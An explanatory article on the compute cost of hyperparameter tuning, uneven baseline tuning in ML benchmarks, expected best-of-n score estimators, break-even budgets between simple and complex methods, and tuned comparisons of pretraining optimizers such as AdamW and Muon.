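# The compute cost of tuning complex models, fair benchmarking, and when a simpler method is the rational choice

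## What tuning is and why it costs more for complex methods

Hyperparameter tuning is the search for good values of the settings that govern how a machine-learning model trains. Training learns the model's weights, the numbers (often millions or billions of them) that turn an input into a prediction, but someone has to choose these settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. They include the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, and the number of layers in a neural network. There is rarely a formula for the right value, so people train the model, look at the score, change something and train it again.

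A trial is one training run with one choice of hyperparameters. The search space is the set of hyperparameter values that trials can draw from. The tuning budget is how much a researcher can spend on trials, measured in runs, money or GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of running one graphics processor, the chip on which most models train.

Researchers usually split their data three ways: training data to fit the weights, validation data to score the trials and choose the best, and test data that they don't use until the end. They need the test data because the best validation score is partly luck. The highest of a hundred noisy scores will overstate the model's performance, and the highest of a thousand will overstate it more.

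Tuning matters for benchmarks because researchers compare a new method against an established one, called the baseline. If the new method had a hundred trials and the baseline had one, the extra trials could account for the whole gap between them. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026), a paper on models that learn from databases, makes this argument and extends it to two methods that researchers tuned in different ways. The obvious remedy is to tune both equally, but the first problem is the compute this requires.

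### Ways to search

In a grid search, the researcher picks a few values for each hyperparameter and runs every combination. The number of trials is the number of values for each hyperparameter, multiplied together. With five values each, three hyperparameters need 5³ = 125 trials and seven need 5⁷ = 78,125.

Random search draws each trial at random from the same space. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that this wastes fewer trials than grid search because only a few hyperparameters tend to matter on any one dataset. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, a grid of nine trials tests three values of it, while nine random trials test nine. Researchers can't simply build a finer grid around the important hyperparameters, because they differ between datasets. In experiments with small neural networks that had seven hyperparameters, Bergstra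 and Bengio estimated that between one and four mattered on each dataset. The learning rate always did, but which others mattered varied. Random searches of 8 trials matched or beat grid searches that averaged 100 trials.

Adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next trial. Bayesian optimization, a common version, uses a statistical model to predict the score of untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries settings where the score looks promising or the uncertainty is large. This tends to need fewer trials than random search, but each trial has to wait for earlier results, whereas random trials can all run at once given enough machines. Google's guide *A scientific approach to improving model performance* recommends quasi-random search (random-looking points that cover the space more evenly) while people are still exploring a problem, and Bayesian optimization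 afterwards.

Stopping poor trials early also reduces the compute needed for tuning. For example, 64 trials of 8 GPU-hours each would take 512 GPU-hours to run in full. If instead all 64 run for one hour, the best 32 continue to the two-hour mark, the best 16 to the four-hour mark, and the best 8 to the end, the total is 160 GPU-hours. However, this procedure discards settings that start slowly but would have ended well.

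### The cost arithmetic

How many random trials are enough? Say that the good settings fill a share *p* of the search space. One random trial misses them with probability 1 − *p*, and *T* independent trials all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The chance that at least one trial hits is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

For the best 5% of the space, *p* is 0.05, and the chance first passes 95% at *T* = 59. (Someone who insists on the best 1% needs 299.) The bill then depends on what one trial costs:

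| Search | Trials | At 1 GPU-minute a trial | At 8 GPU-hours a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 95% chance of the best 5% | 59 | about 1 GPU-hour | 472 GPU-hours |
| Grid, five values, 3 hyperparameters | 125 | about 2 GPU-hours | 1,000 GPU-hours |
| Grid, five values, 7 hyperparameters | 78,125 | about 1,300 GPU-hours | 625,000 GPU-hours |

The same 59 trials take an hour for the simple method and, on a single GPU, nearly three weeks for the complex one. A researcher with one GPU and a deadline will run all 59 for the simple method and perhaps five for the complex one. Five random trials have a 23% chance of finding a configuration in the best 5%.

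The formula does not depend on the number of hyperparameters, so 59 trials are enough for two hyperparameters or for thirty. But the best 5% of a space can be excellent or mediocre, and adding hyperparameters tends to make it worse. Suppose a setting is good only if every hyperparameter that matters is in the correct third of its range. With one such hyperparameter, a third of the space is good, and 8 trials give a 95% chance of finding a good setting. With three, 1 in 27 settings is good, and the same chance requires 80 trials. With seven, 1 in 2,187 is good, and it requires about 6,550. In that last space, 59 trials would still probably reach the best 5%, but almost all the settings there would be bad.

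Real search spaces are easier to search than this because few hyperparameters matter at once, but adding hyperparameters can still increase the number of trials needed. Bergstra and Bengio added data preprocessing options to their small networks, which raised the number of hyperparameters from seven to nine. Random search then needed 32 trials instead of 8 to beat the old grid results consistently. With 64 or more trials, it found better models in the larger space than it had in the smaller one. The extra settings were therefore a handicap only for people without enough compute to search them.

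They also tried deep belief networks, an older kind of layered model with up to 32 hyperparameters. Even a grid with only two values for each would need over four billion trials. Experts had tuned these networks partly by hand, using an average of 41 trials. Random search with 128 trials did worse than the experts on three of eight datasets, matched them on four and did better on one. The regions of good settings were small, and random trials often missed them. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, a 2011 conference paper, had already found that random search was unreliable for these networks and that adaptive methods did better.

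### Three meanings of "simpler"

People may call a method simpler because each trial takes less compute, because it has fewer hyperparameters, or because it has fewer components that someone has to implement, understand and maintain. A method can be simpler in one of these ways but not the others. For example, a small network with fifteen hyperparameters to tune needs little compute per trial but has a large search space, while a giant language model with only the learning rate left to tune needs a lot of compute per trial but has a small search space.

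Much of the recent evidence on tuning concerns optimizers, which also show how the three meanings can differ. During training, a computer repeatedly calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW, the standard choice for language models, scales each weight's update according to that weight's recent gradients. Muon, which dates from 2024, processes a whole weight matrix at once. It takes a running average *M* of the matrix's gradients and uses a few rounds of matrix multiplication, called the Newton–Schulz iteration, to replace *M* with a nearly orthogonal matrix. This keeps a few directions from dominating the update. (If *M* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ is the singular value decomposition, Muon steps along roughly *UV*ᵀ.) *On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen,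 2026) describes AdamW and its parent Adam as the method of choice for about a decade, but reports that Muon and its variants now outnumber AdamW among the highest-scoring language models whose makers disclose the optimizer.

Muon has more components than AdamW, partly because it includes AdamW. According to *BMuon* (2026), Muon handles only the weight matrices inside the network, and AdamW still updates the biases, the embeddings and the output layer. Large models add further complexity because engineers split each matrix across many GPUs, and Muon needs the whole matrix. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a training system that sends the pieces of each momentum matrix to one GPU, which orthogonalizes the matrix and sends the results back.

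Muon also needs more compute per step, though how much more depends on the scale. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) put the extra running time at under 3% in *Muon*, the optimizer's code repository. *DMuon* (2026) reports that the extra compute grows rapidly with matrix size and can become a substantial part of each training step.

However, Muon hardly looks more complex than AdamW when judged by its number of hyperparameters. Jordan and colleagues advise anyone who replaces a tuned AdamW with Muon to tune only Muon's learning rate. Tuning that one hyperparameter takes very little compute, provided that somebody has already tuned AdamW.

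Fewer hyperparameters do not guarantee easier tuning. Google lists two for Nesterov momentum, an older optimizer, and four for Adam. Yet *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) reports that AdamW scored higher than Nesterov momentum when every optimizer got the same number of trials, largely because good search spaces for Nesterov momentum are hard to construct.

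### Why honest researchers tune unevenly

Complex methods take more compute to tune, which alone would make tuning uneven, but researchers also know some methods better than others. People who have spent a year on a method know which settings are delicate and what range is worth searching, but they know the baseline only from its paper. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, suspect that a hyperparameter search cannot make up for this lack of experience. Some of what an expert does, such as centring the data or choosing a particular initialization, never enters the search space because the expert thinks it too trivial to write down.

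Their case study was a benchmark for predicting film ratings, on which researchers had reported five years of steady progress over matrix factorization, an old technique that describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers. Earlier authors had reported an error of 0.8197 for the Bayesian version. Rendle and colleagues set up the same method carefully and got 0.7633, slightly below the best of the new methods at 0.7634. The correction to this one baseline was about three times as large as the progress reported on the benchmark between 2013 and 2017. They concede that the newer methods might also improve with better tuning, so the result does not establish that matrix factorization is the best method, but it does show that the published ranking was unreliable.

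Researchers often copy baseline scores from older papers instead of rerunning the models. The Well, a large collection of physics simulations, came with scores for several models that were meant only as illustrations, with almost no tuning and a 12-hour limit on each run. Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* that other researchers then reused those scores as if they came from tuned models. Pincha and colleagues ran a short search on one of the architectures, trying some tens of configurations per task under the same 12-hour limit. The tuned model beat the published scores for that architecture and its close relative on 15 of 17 tasks. On one task the error fell from above 10 to 0.13, on a scale where always predicting the average scores 1. The compute required helps explain why nobody had done this before, since trying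 twenty configurations per task could take up to 4,080 GPU-hours for a single model.

Copying is common enough to measure. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, extracted the results of 885 papers on graph learning, which deals with data in the form of networks. In 67.1% of them, at least one score was significantly worse than a score that another paper had already recorded for the same method. This figure is imprecise because a paper with many results is more likely to include at least one such score, and some of the matched scores may come from different test conditions. But the gaps are often large. In 38.5% of cases, replacing the reported score with the best published one closed at least half of the method's distance to the record. The problem was milder on a group of datasets whose maintainers keep a public leaderboard, where the best score is easy to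 look up.

Some papers omit a strong baseline. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022), a review, describes deep-learning papers that compare only against other deep-learning methods, and later papers that repeat the weak comparison because they reuse the experimental design. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington (2026) had a language model build simple baselines for 36 tasks taken from studies in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*-family journals that presented new deep-learning methods. The typical simple baseline matched or beat the deep model in 12 of those tasks.

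Researchers can neglect baselines without acting in bad faith. A month spent strengthening a baseline shrinks the new method's advantage, and Rendle and colleagues point out that good results with an old method seldom count as worth publishing. They contrast this with the Netflix Prize, a public contest in predicting film ratings that rewarded low error whatever the method. Contestants kept rerunning plain matrix factorization and lowered its error from about 0.94 to about 0.90, when a difference of 0.01 was considered large. Ordinary research lacks that incentive. Dahl and colleagues observe that researchers who propose a new method also control the baselines, so the least careful experiments tend to look the most impressive.

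Researchers have drawn four conclusions from this. Some, including Stephen Merity in an essay on language models, argue for the simpler method when the tuning budget is small, because the complex one will never get the trials it needs. Others want to compare methods at their best, with each tuned on an effectively unlimited budget. A third group treats the tuning procedure as part of the method and scores the two together under a fixed budget. A fourth group asks only that papers disclose how much compute each result took, so that readers can judge whether the gain was worth it.

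## The view that a limited budget favours the simpler method

In *Backing off towards simplicity* (2017), an essay based on a conference talk, language-model researcher Stephen Merity advises researchers to start with a simple, fast baseline and improve it as much as they can before adding anything. When a model trains in minutes, researchers can tune its hyperparameters over many runs and do ablations (removing one component at a time and retraining to see whether the score falls). A simple model is also easier to debug because it isn't powerful enough to perform well despite a mistake. People with slow models tend to skip these steps, and Merity thinks this is why deep learning models end up full of parts that nobody has shown to be useful.

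Merity doesn't expect intuition to make up for the missing experiments. He and James Bradbury designed a fast alternative to the LSTM (long short-term memory, then a standard network for processing text one word at a time). They expected it to be faster but no more accurate, and Merity was shocked at how well it did. He is open to complex models, but he wants researchers to approach them one component at a time, knowing the benefits and drawbacks of each addition.

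Two years later, Merity (2019) followed his own advice in *Single Headed Attention RNN*, training an LSTM-based language model on one desktop GPU in about a day, with almost no tuning. On a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text, it scored 1.07 bits per character, where lower is better. The best Transformer in his comparison scored 0.99 with nearly twice as many parameters, and a smaller one scored 1.02. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, look back at earlier text through an operation called attention, which they run in many parallel copies, or heads. Reducing the four heads in Merity's model to one raised its score only to 1.08 and more than halved the training time. He asked whether the field had taken on a "complexity tax" without noticing.

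His results also show a risk with slow models. When he removed attention, the score worsened to 1.33, but he ran that version with settings chosen for the four-head model. Another group's LSTM of about the same size, also without attention, scored 1.195. So some of the apparent gain from attention is probably due to tuning.

Fu and Menzies (2017), in *Easy over Hard*, made the same argument about software engineering. Another group had trained a convolutional neural network (CNN) for 14 hours to predict how pairs of questions on a programming forum relate to each other. It beat a support vector machine, an older classifier that needs less compute, by 0.841 to 0.656 on a measure of accuracy called F1. Fu and Menzies tuned four hyperparameters of the support vector machine with a simple evolutionary search, which took 10 minutes and raised its score to 0.899. They didn't rerun the CNN, so their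 result doesn't show which method is better when both are properly tuned. But at 14 hours a run, 20 trials of the CNN would have taken nearly 12 days.

### The expected best of *n* trials

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, provided a way to calculate how small a budget has to be before the simple method wins. For every *n*, they plot the score a researcher should expect from the best of *n* random trials. They call this quantity expected validation performance, though "expected best-of-*n* score" is a plainer name.

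In a random search the trials are independent, and their scores all come from the same distribution. Let *V* be the score of one trial. The best of *n* trials is at most *v* only if every one of them is at most *v*, so

P(best of *n* ≤ *v*) = P(*V* ≤ *v*)^*n*.

The probability that the best score is exactly *v* is the probability that it is at most *v*, minus the probability that it is below *v*:

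P(best of *n* = *v*) = P(*V* ≤ *v*)^*n* − P(*V* < *v*)^*n*.

Multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up gives the expected best-of-*n* score:

E[best of *n*] = Σ *v* · (P(*V* ≤ *v*)^*n* − P(*V* < *v*)^*n*).

Nobody knows the true distribution, so Dodge and colleagues estimate P(*V* ≤ *v*) as the share of the researcher's *B* completed trials that scored *v* or less. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, the *i*-th score gets the weight (*i*^*n* − (*i* − 1)^*n*) / *B*^*n*.

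Suppose that three trials scored 0.70, 0.74 and 0.80. For *n* = 1 the weights are equal and the estimate is the plain average, 0.747. For *n* = 2 the weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, which gives 0.769. For *n* = 3 the estimate is 0.781.

The curve requires no extra training because the search already produces the trials. The researcher multiplies *n* by the average compute per trial to get the total compute. If the curves of a simple and a complex method cross, the crossing is the break-even budget, above which the complex method is expected to score higher.

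### Where the curves crossed

Dodge and colleagues first compared logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with a CNN at sorting sentences from film reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive. Each method got 50 random trials. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets up to about 10 trials, and the CNN was ahead after that.

Comparing the methods by number of trials favours the CNN here, because a CNN trial took 39 seconds on a GPU, while a logistic regression trial took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor. All 50 logistic regression trials took 78 seconds, and the best of them scored 39.8%. The CNN needed about 16 trials, or just over 10 minutes, before its expected score reached 39.5%. Its best score was 40.5%, which amounts to only about eight more correct sentences than logistic regression in a validation set of 1,101.

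Dodge and colleagues found larger gaps in a second experiment, which compared three ways of supplying one classifier with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. The first, GloVe, gives each word a fixed list. The other two use ELMo, a pretrained language model whose numbers for a word depend on the sentence around it. One leaves ELMo frozen, and the other fine-tunes it, which means continuing to train it on the new task.

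| Embeddings | Average time per trial | Trials in one day | Best accuracy in 50 trials | Budget at which it leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 27 minutes | 53 | 87.6% | under 2 hours |
| GloVe and frozen ELMo | 1.9 hours | 12 | 91.4% | about 6 hours to 1 day |
| GloVe and fine-tuned ELMo | 4.5 hours | 5 | 92.2% | 10 days |

The first crossing has little to do with tuning, because in under two hours a researcher can finish four trials with GloVe and at most one with ELMo. The second is a better example of Merity's point, because fine-tuning ELMo still performs worse than freezing it after a day, which is enough time for several trials. An earlier study had concluded that freezing ELMo was better than fine-tuning it. Dodge and colleagues also found freezing better with up to a day of compute, but they found fine-tuning better with ten days.

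Dodge and colleagues also estimated the budgets needed to reach published scores. The paper that introduced SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, reported that its own model, DGEM, beat three others. In random searches, the weakest baseline, which mostly counts overlapping words, needed an expected 2 trials to match its published score, while DGEM needed 20. After 100 trials each, DGEM and the word-overlap baseline had the same best accuracy, 81.2%, and the other two models had passed both. For BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model, matching the published score took about 18 days on one GPU. These figures are rough because the original papers didn't report their search spaces, so Dodge and colleagues had to guess them. Still, people who adopt a complex method with a small budget shouldn't expect to match its published score.

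### The dispute over estimators

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the original estimator is too low on average, because its formula amounts to drawing *n* times from the observed scores with replacement. In the three-trial example, two draws can both be 0.70, and even three draws can miss 0.80. Tang and colleagues remove this bias by averaging the best score over every set of *n* different trials. For *n* = 2 there are three such pairs, whose best scores are 0.74, 0.80 and 0.80, so the estimate rises from 0.769 to 0.78. In general, the *i*-th lowest score gets the weight C(*i* − 1, *n* − 1) / C(*B*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

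The bias matters for this debate because it is proportional to the spread of a method's scores. With 25 trials and evenly spread scores, the original estimate at *n* = 25 is too low by about 2% of the range. The bias lowers the estimate more for methods that are sensitive to their settings, as complex methods often are, though some structurally complex optimizers are among the easiest to tune. Tang and colleagues found a case where the bias reversed the ranking of two methods. They simulated searches of 25 trials each from real document classification results. From *n* = 20 to 25, the averaged estimate put a plain feed-forward network ahead of an LSTM, although the LSTM was truly ahead.

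Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that bias is only part of an estimator's error, since an unbiased estimator can still be far off on most samples. They ran 100 trials each of a CNN and a simpler linear model, and with all 100, every estimator ranked the CNN higher. They then repeatedly drew smaller samples of 15 to 30 trials and counted how often each estimator wrongly ranked the linear model higher. The unbiased estimator did so more often than the original, and they recommend the original.

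However, they tested the estimators only with *n* equal to the number of trials in the sample, where the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed. The estimator that did worse was therefore equivalent to the common practice of comparing each method's best result. The test doesn't show which estimator does better at smaller *n*, where researchers would look for a crossing.

The choice of estimator may matter less than the shortage of data. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, took two samples of 25 trials from the same document-classification results. On one sample, the LSTM overtook the simpler network after 20 trials according to the original estimator and after 13 according to the unbiased one. On the other, it never did according to either estimator. Neither estimator indicates that its result could change this much between samples. Tang and colleagues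 had already shown that resampling the observed trials, the usual way to get a margin of error, fails. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by *n* = 20.

Lourie and colleagues instead put a band around the distribution of single-trial scores and raise its edges to the *n*-th power, as in the derivation above. The resulting band contains the whole curve with a known probability. Bounding the curve out to *n* trials at 80% confidence takes about 6.25 times *n* trials, so 50 trials bound it only out to *n* = 8. The curves for logistic regression and the CNN cross at about 10 trials, just beyond that range.

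The argument is meant to help people with limited budgets, but someone who can run only ten trials of a complex method would need about 63 to find out whether ten are enough. They have to rely on trials that other people ran and published, which is one reason Dodge and colleagues also drew up a checklist of what papers should report.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a trial of the simple method takes 0.1 GPU-hour, and its score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.70 and 0.80. A trial of the complex method takes 10 GPU-hours, and its score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.60 and 0.90. Both methods average 0.75 on a single trial.

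For a score *V* uniform between 0 and 1, P(*V* ≤ *v*) is *v*, so the best of *n* scores is at most *v* with probability *v*^*n*, and its expected value is *n*/(*n* + 1). For a score uniform over any other range, the expected best of *n* is the lower end plus the width of the range times *n*/(*n* + 1).

| Budget (GPU-hours) | Simple trials | Simple score | Complex trials | Complex score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
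| 1 | 10 | 0.791 | 0 | none |
| 10 | 100 | 0.799 | 1 | 0.750 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.800 | 2 | 0.800 |
| 50 | 500 | 0.800 | 5 | 0.850 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.800 | 10 | 0.873 |

The two methods break even at a budget of 20 GPU-hours. With equal numbers of trials, the simple method would never be ahead, because the two tie at one trial and the complex method leads from the second. The simple method's advantage comes entirely from using less compute per trial, so a benchmark that gave both methods 20 trials would not show it.

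By the time the complex method catches up, the simple one has practically reached its ceiling, the score it would get with unlimited tuning. So the break-even point depends mainly on the complex method. Its expected score is its own ceiling minus its range divided by *n* + 1. Setting this equal to the simple method's ceiling gives

*n* = (range of the complex method / difference between the ceilings) − 1.

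In this example, break-even takes 0.30/0.10 − 1 = 2 trials. If the complex method's ceiling were only 0.01 higher than the simple one's, with the same range, break-even would take 29 trials and 290 GPU-hours. Large budgets are worth having when the complex method's ceiling is much higher, but many published improvements are small.

If two methods perform equally well when fully tuned, the more complex one may never overtake the simpler one, however large the budget. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this for methods that learn to control robots or play games from recordings. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, needs the least compute of these methods and often ranked near the bottom in earlier comparisons. Most methods got about 200 trials on each dataset. On Atari games, a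 version of behaviour cloning that copies only the better recordings came first of five methods, and the plain version came second. On robot control and navigation tasks, a more elaborate method led and cloning ranked nearer the middle.

Expected scores also leave out risk. At 20 GPU-hours the two methods have the same expected score, but the simple method will almost certainly score within a few thousandths of 0.80. The complex one has a 44% chance of finishing below 0.80, because each of its two trials has a 2/3 chance of doing so. At 100 GPU-hours the complex method's chance of finishing below 0.80 is under 2%.

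### What the break-even budget depends on

The example assumes that both searches are random and start from scratch, that no good default settings are available, and that whoever is choosing the method will never exceed the present budget. It also assumes that scores are uniformly distributed, which favours the complex method.

Lourie, He and Cho (2025) derived the shape of the top of the score distribution in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*. Close to the best setting, the score falls roughly with the square of the distance from it. If *k* hyperparameters matter, the settings that score within *s* of the maximum fill a *k*-dimensional ellipsoid whose width grows with √*s*, so the chance that a random trial lands among them grows with *s*^(*k*/2). Scores are uniformly distributed when *k* = 2, which gives a trial a 1 in 10 chance of landing in the top tenth of the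 range, but the chance falls to 1 in 100 when *k* = 4. They ran 1,024 trials on each of three tasks, and their formula, with an allowance for random noise, fitted the best 34% to 57% of the scores.

The following rough estimates simplify by applying the same shape to the complex method's whole range. If four hyperparameters matter instead of two, the complex method needs 7 trials to match the simpler one, and the break-even budget rises from 20 to 70 GPU-hours. With six, it rises to 190. This supports Merity's view, at least for complex methods with more hyperparameters that matter.

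Using a better search than random favours the complex method, which could make more of each compute-heavy trial, while the simple method is already at its ceiling. The choice of search procedure should also depend on the budget. *When to Use Which?* (2026), a study of tuning for configurable software, found that procedures which concentrate on the most promising region did best with small budgets, and those which explore widely did better with large ones. In the example, though, the effect would be slight, because an adaptive search has almost nothing to learn from with only two trials. Smarter search can lower a break-even budget of 190 GPU-hours much more than one of 20.

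Good defaults can have a larger effect. Omi and colleagues built defaults for six methods by pooling the top 10% of trials from each task in one set and taking the median value of each hyperparameter. On 25 tasks outside that set, the average score was 0.47 with the software library's defaults, 0.70 with the new defaults, and 0.93 with full tuning on each task. The new defaults therefore gave half the benefit of tuning without any trials on the task itself.

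Suppose a default did as much for the complex method in the example, taking it halfway from its average score of 0.75 to its ceiling of 0.90. Its first run would then score 0.825, and the break-even budget would fall to 10 GPU-hours, which is enough for one run. However, somebody has to run the trials behind the defaults, and Omi and colleagues used nearly a million GPU-hours for their whole study. A complex method that came out last month has no such trials behind it. Defaults therefore help established methods, whether simple or complex, and the argument for simplicity is strongest against new complex methods.

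Defaults also weaken the claim that a fast baseline benefits from a great many runs. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) reports experiments on tabular data in which 200 configurations chosen in advance on artificial datasets scored higher on average than a random search over 4,000. The random search did best with 500 to 750 configurations. Larger searches did worse because they overfitted the validation data, picking settings that scored well there by chance.

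The best-of-*n* curve can't show this overfitting, since it tracks the best validation score so far, which never falls as trials are added. The correction also differs between methods. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that the overfitting grew with the number of trials and was mildest for the elastic net, a simple linear model. It was worse for a neural network and worse still for two methods that combine many decision trees. A simple method that runs a thousand trials may lose some of its validation score on new data, but a complex method may lose more per trial. Where the complex method loses more overall, the true break-even budget is higher than the curves suggest.

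The assumption about future spending is the easiest to get wrong. A buyer with 10 GPU-hours this month should choose the simple method if that is all they will ever have. If another 90 are coming, the simple method will still be at 0.80 when they arrive, while the complex one is expected to reach 0.873. The buyer should therefore compare their total budget with the break-even point. The compute a method needs can also fall over time. Merity believes that what needs a cluster of machines one year often runs on a consumer machine the next, mainly because people find more efficient ways to do something once they know it is possible. If he is right, the break-even budget for a given method falls while the buyer waits.

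Someone who wants to know whether more tuning would help can fit the formula of Lourie, He and Cho to the trials they have already run. In the paper's tests, 48 trials were enough to extend the curve, with margins of error, beyond the 48th trial, whereas the older bands stopped being informative after 8. But 48 trials of the complex method in the example would take 480 GPU-hours, far more than the budget allows.

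The buyer can also combine the two methods. Ten simple trials take one GPU-hour and give an expected best score of 0.791. Adding one complex trial and keeping the better model raises the expected score to about 0.811 for 11 GPU-hours, compared with 0.799 from spending all 11 on the simple method. The complex trial will fail to beat the simple model about 64% of the time, and the expected score already accounts for this. With two complex trials, for a total of 21 GPU-hours, it is about 0.826. For someone who just wants a good model, the complex method is therefore worth trying from about 10 GPU-hours, half the break-even budget, provided that they tune the simple one first. This is close to what Merity recommended in 2017. The calculation leaves out the time needed to implement and debug the complex method, which can easily cost more than 10 GPU-hours.

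## The view that every method should be tuned to its limit

A company about to spend $10 million on pretraining a language model (the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text) gets little help from advice for people with small budgets. It will do this once, with one optimizer and one choice of hyperparameters. If another optimizer reaches the same quality 1.1 times as fast, switching saves about $900,000. At 1.4 times as fast, it saves about $2.9 million. Spending $100,000 on tuning is a small expense by comparison. The company wants to know which optimizer performs best when fully tuned, and has little reason to care which one is ahead after five trials.

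A comparison at a small budget also mixes up how good a method's best settings are with how easy they are to find. Suppose method A scores 0.80 at any settings, while method B scores 0.90 in a tenth of its search space and 0.60 everywhere else. Method A has the higher expected best score for up to 10 random trials, and method B leads from the 11th. If the researcher had halved method B's search space but kept all the good settings, it would lead from the 5th trial. The ranking at a small budget therefore depends partly on the bounds chosen for the search space, even though each method's best possible score stays the same.

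Real optimizers differ in this respect too. On a benchmark called AlgoPerf, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) found that Muon gains substantially more from separate tuning on each task than NAdamW does. (NAdamW is AdamW with Nesterov momentum, which looks slightly ahead when it averages the gradients.)

### Tuning eleven optimizers in three phases

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026) is the most thorough attempt to compare optimizers tuned to their limits. It compares AdamW with ten rivals on language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters (weights). Most of the rivals' developers had claimed that their optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

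Wen and colleagues judged each run by its final loss on held-out web text. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better, and a method's "ceiling" is its lowest loss. To turn losses into speedups, they fitted a curve for each model size to AdamW's loss *L* as the number of training tokens *D* grows:

*L*(*D*) = α*D*^(−*B*) + β.

They used the curve to find how many tokens AdamW would need to match a rival optimizer's loss. The speedup is that number divided by the number of tokens the rival used. They trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter because 20 is a common estimate of the most compute-efficient ratio, but many developers train for much longer.

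In the first phase, they tuned every optimizer by coordinate descent. They tried a list of values for one hyperparameter while holding the others at their current best values, kept the best value, and moved on to the next hyperparameter. For AdamW they tuned at least eight hyperparameters, including the learning rate, the warmup (the steps over which the learning rate rises at the start), the weight decay (how strongly each step shrinks the weights towards zero) and the batch size (how much text the model processes before each update). Testing every combination of five values for eight hyperparameters would take 390,625 trials, while one pass of coordinate descent takes about 32. On a 300-million-parameter model, a longer warmup lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch lowered it to 3.263. They stopped when no single change improved the loss by more than 0.003.

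They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data. Repeating it on every larger combination would have taken too much compute, so in the second phase they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best value changes with scale. A hyperparameter didn't need retuning if a single value could keep the loss within 0.0064 of the best in all six combinations. By this test, AdamW had four hyperparameters that needed retuning (learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size), while Muon had only the learning rate. They retuned these in six more combinations.

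In the third phase they extrapolated. For each hyperparameter *h* that changes with scale, they fitted a formula to the best values from the twelve combinations, with *N* as the number of parameters:

*h*(*N*, *D*) = α*N*^(−*A*)*D*^(−*B*) + β.

They then used the formula to choose settings for models of 1.2 billion parameters. To check the formula, they ran a full first-phase search for AdamW at that size with 20 tokens per parameter. The formula's settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best from the search.

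### How much of the claimed speedup survived

Much of the claimed speedup came from weak baselines. Many papers had copied AdamW's settings, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006, from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of about 100 million parameters, a gain as large as most developers of rival optimizers had claimed for their methods. The best learning rate for AdamW on their own 130-million-parameter model was 0.008, more than ten times the copied value.

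People may choose low learning rates because high ones are risky. On the 520-million-parameter model, AdamW did best at a learning rate of 0.004, but training failed completely at 0.008. Smaller tuning errors also matter. On the same model, AdamW's loss was 3.135 with the conventional weight decay of 0.1 and 3.110 with 0.2, compared with 3.073 for Muon. Keeping the conventional value would therefore have increased Muon's lead from 0.037 to 0.062.

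Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair, because their best settings differ. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW on the smaller models, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, also warns that using AdamW's hyperparameters for a new optimizer may disadvantage it.

When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer, the largest speedup over AdamW was about 1.4×, on the smallest models. The best optimizers were matrix-based ones such as Muon, Kron and Soap. Soap's developers had tuned their AdamW baseline separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4× was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured (1.2× to 1.3× on the middle sizes).

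The lead shrank as models grew, and at 1.2 billion parameters it was only about 1.1×. The final losses at that size were very close:

| Tokens per parameter | AdamW | NAdamW | Soap | Muon | Muon's lead over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.905 | 2.902 | 2.940 | 2.886 | 0.019 |
| 40 | 2.836 | 2.833 | 2.829 | 2.827 | 0.009 |
| 80 | 2.787 | 2.785 | 2.783 | 2.780 | 0.007 |
| 160 | 2.752 | 2.749 | 2.749 | 2.748 | 0.004 |

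Differences this small are hard to interpret. In the last row, Muon's lead is 0.004. AdamW would need about 8% more data to close it, judging from the 0.035 drop in its loss when its data doubled from 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. But the tuning procedure ignored improvements of up to 0.003, which are equivalent to about 6% more data. Muon's lead also didn't carry over to ten tests of reading and reasoning, where the AdamW model averaged 67.15% and the Muon model 66.98%.

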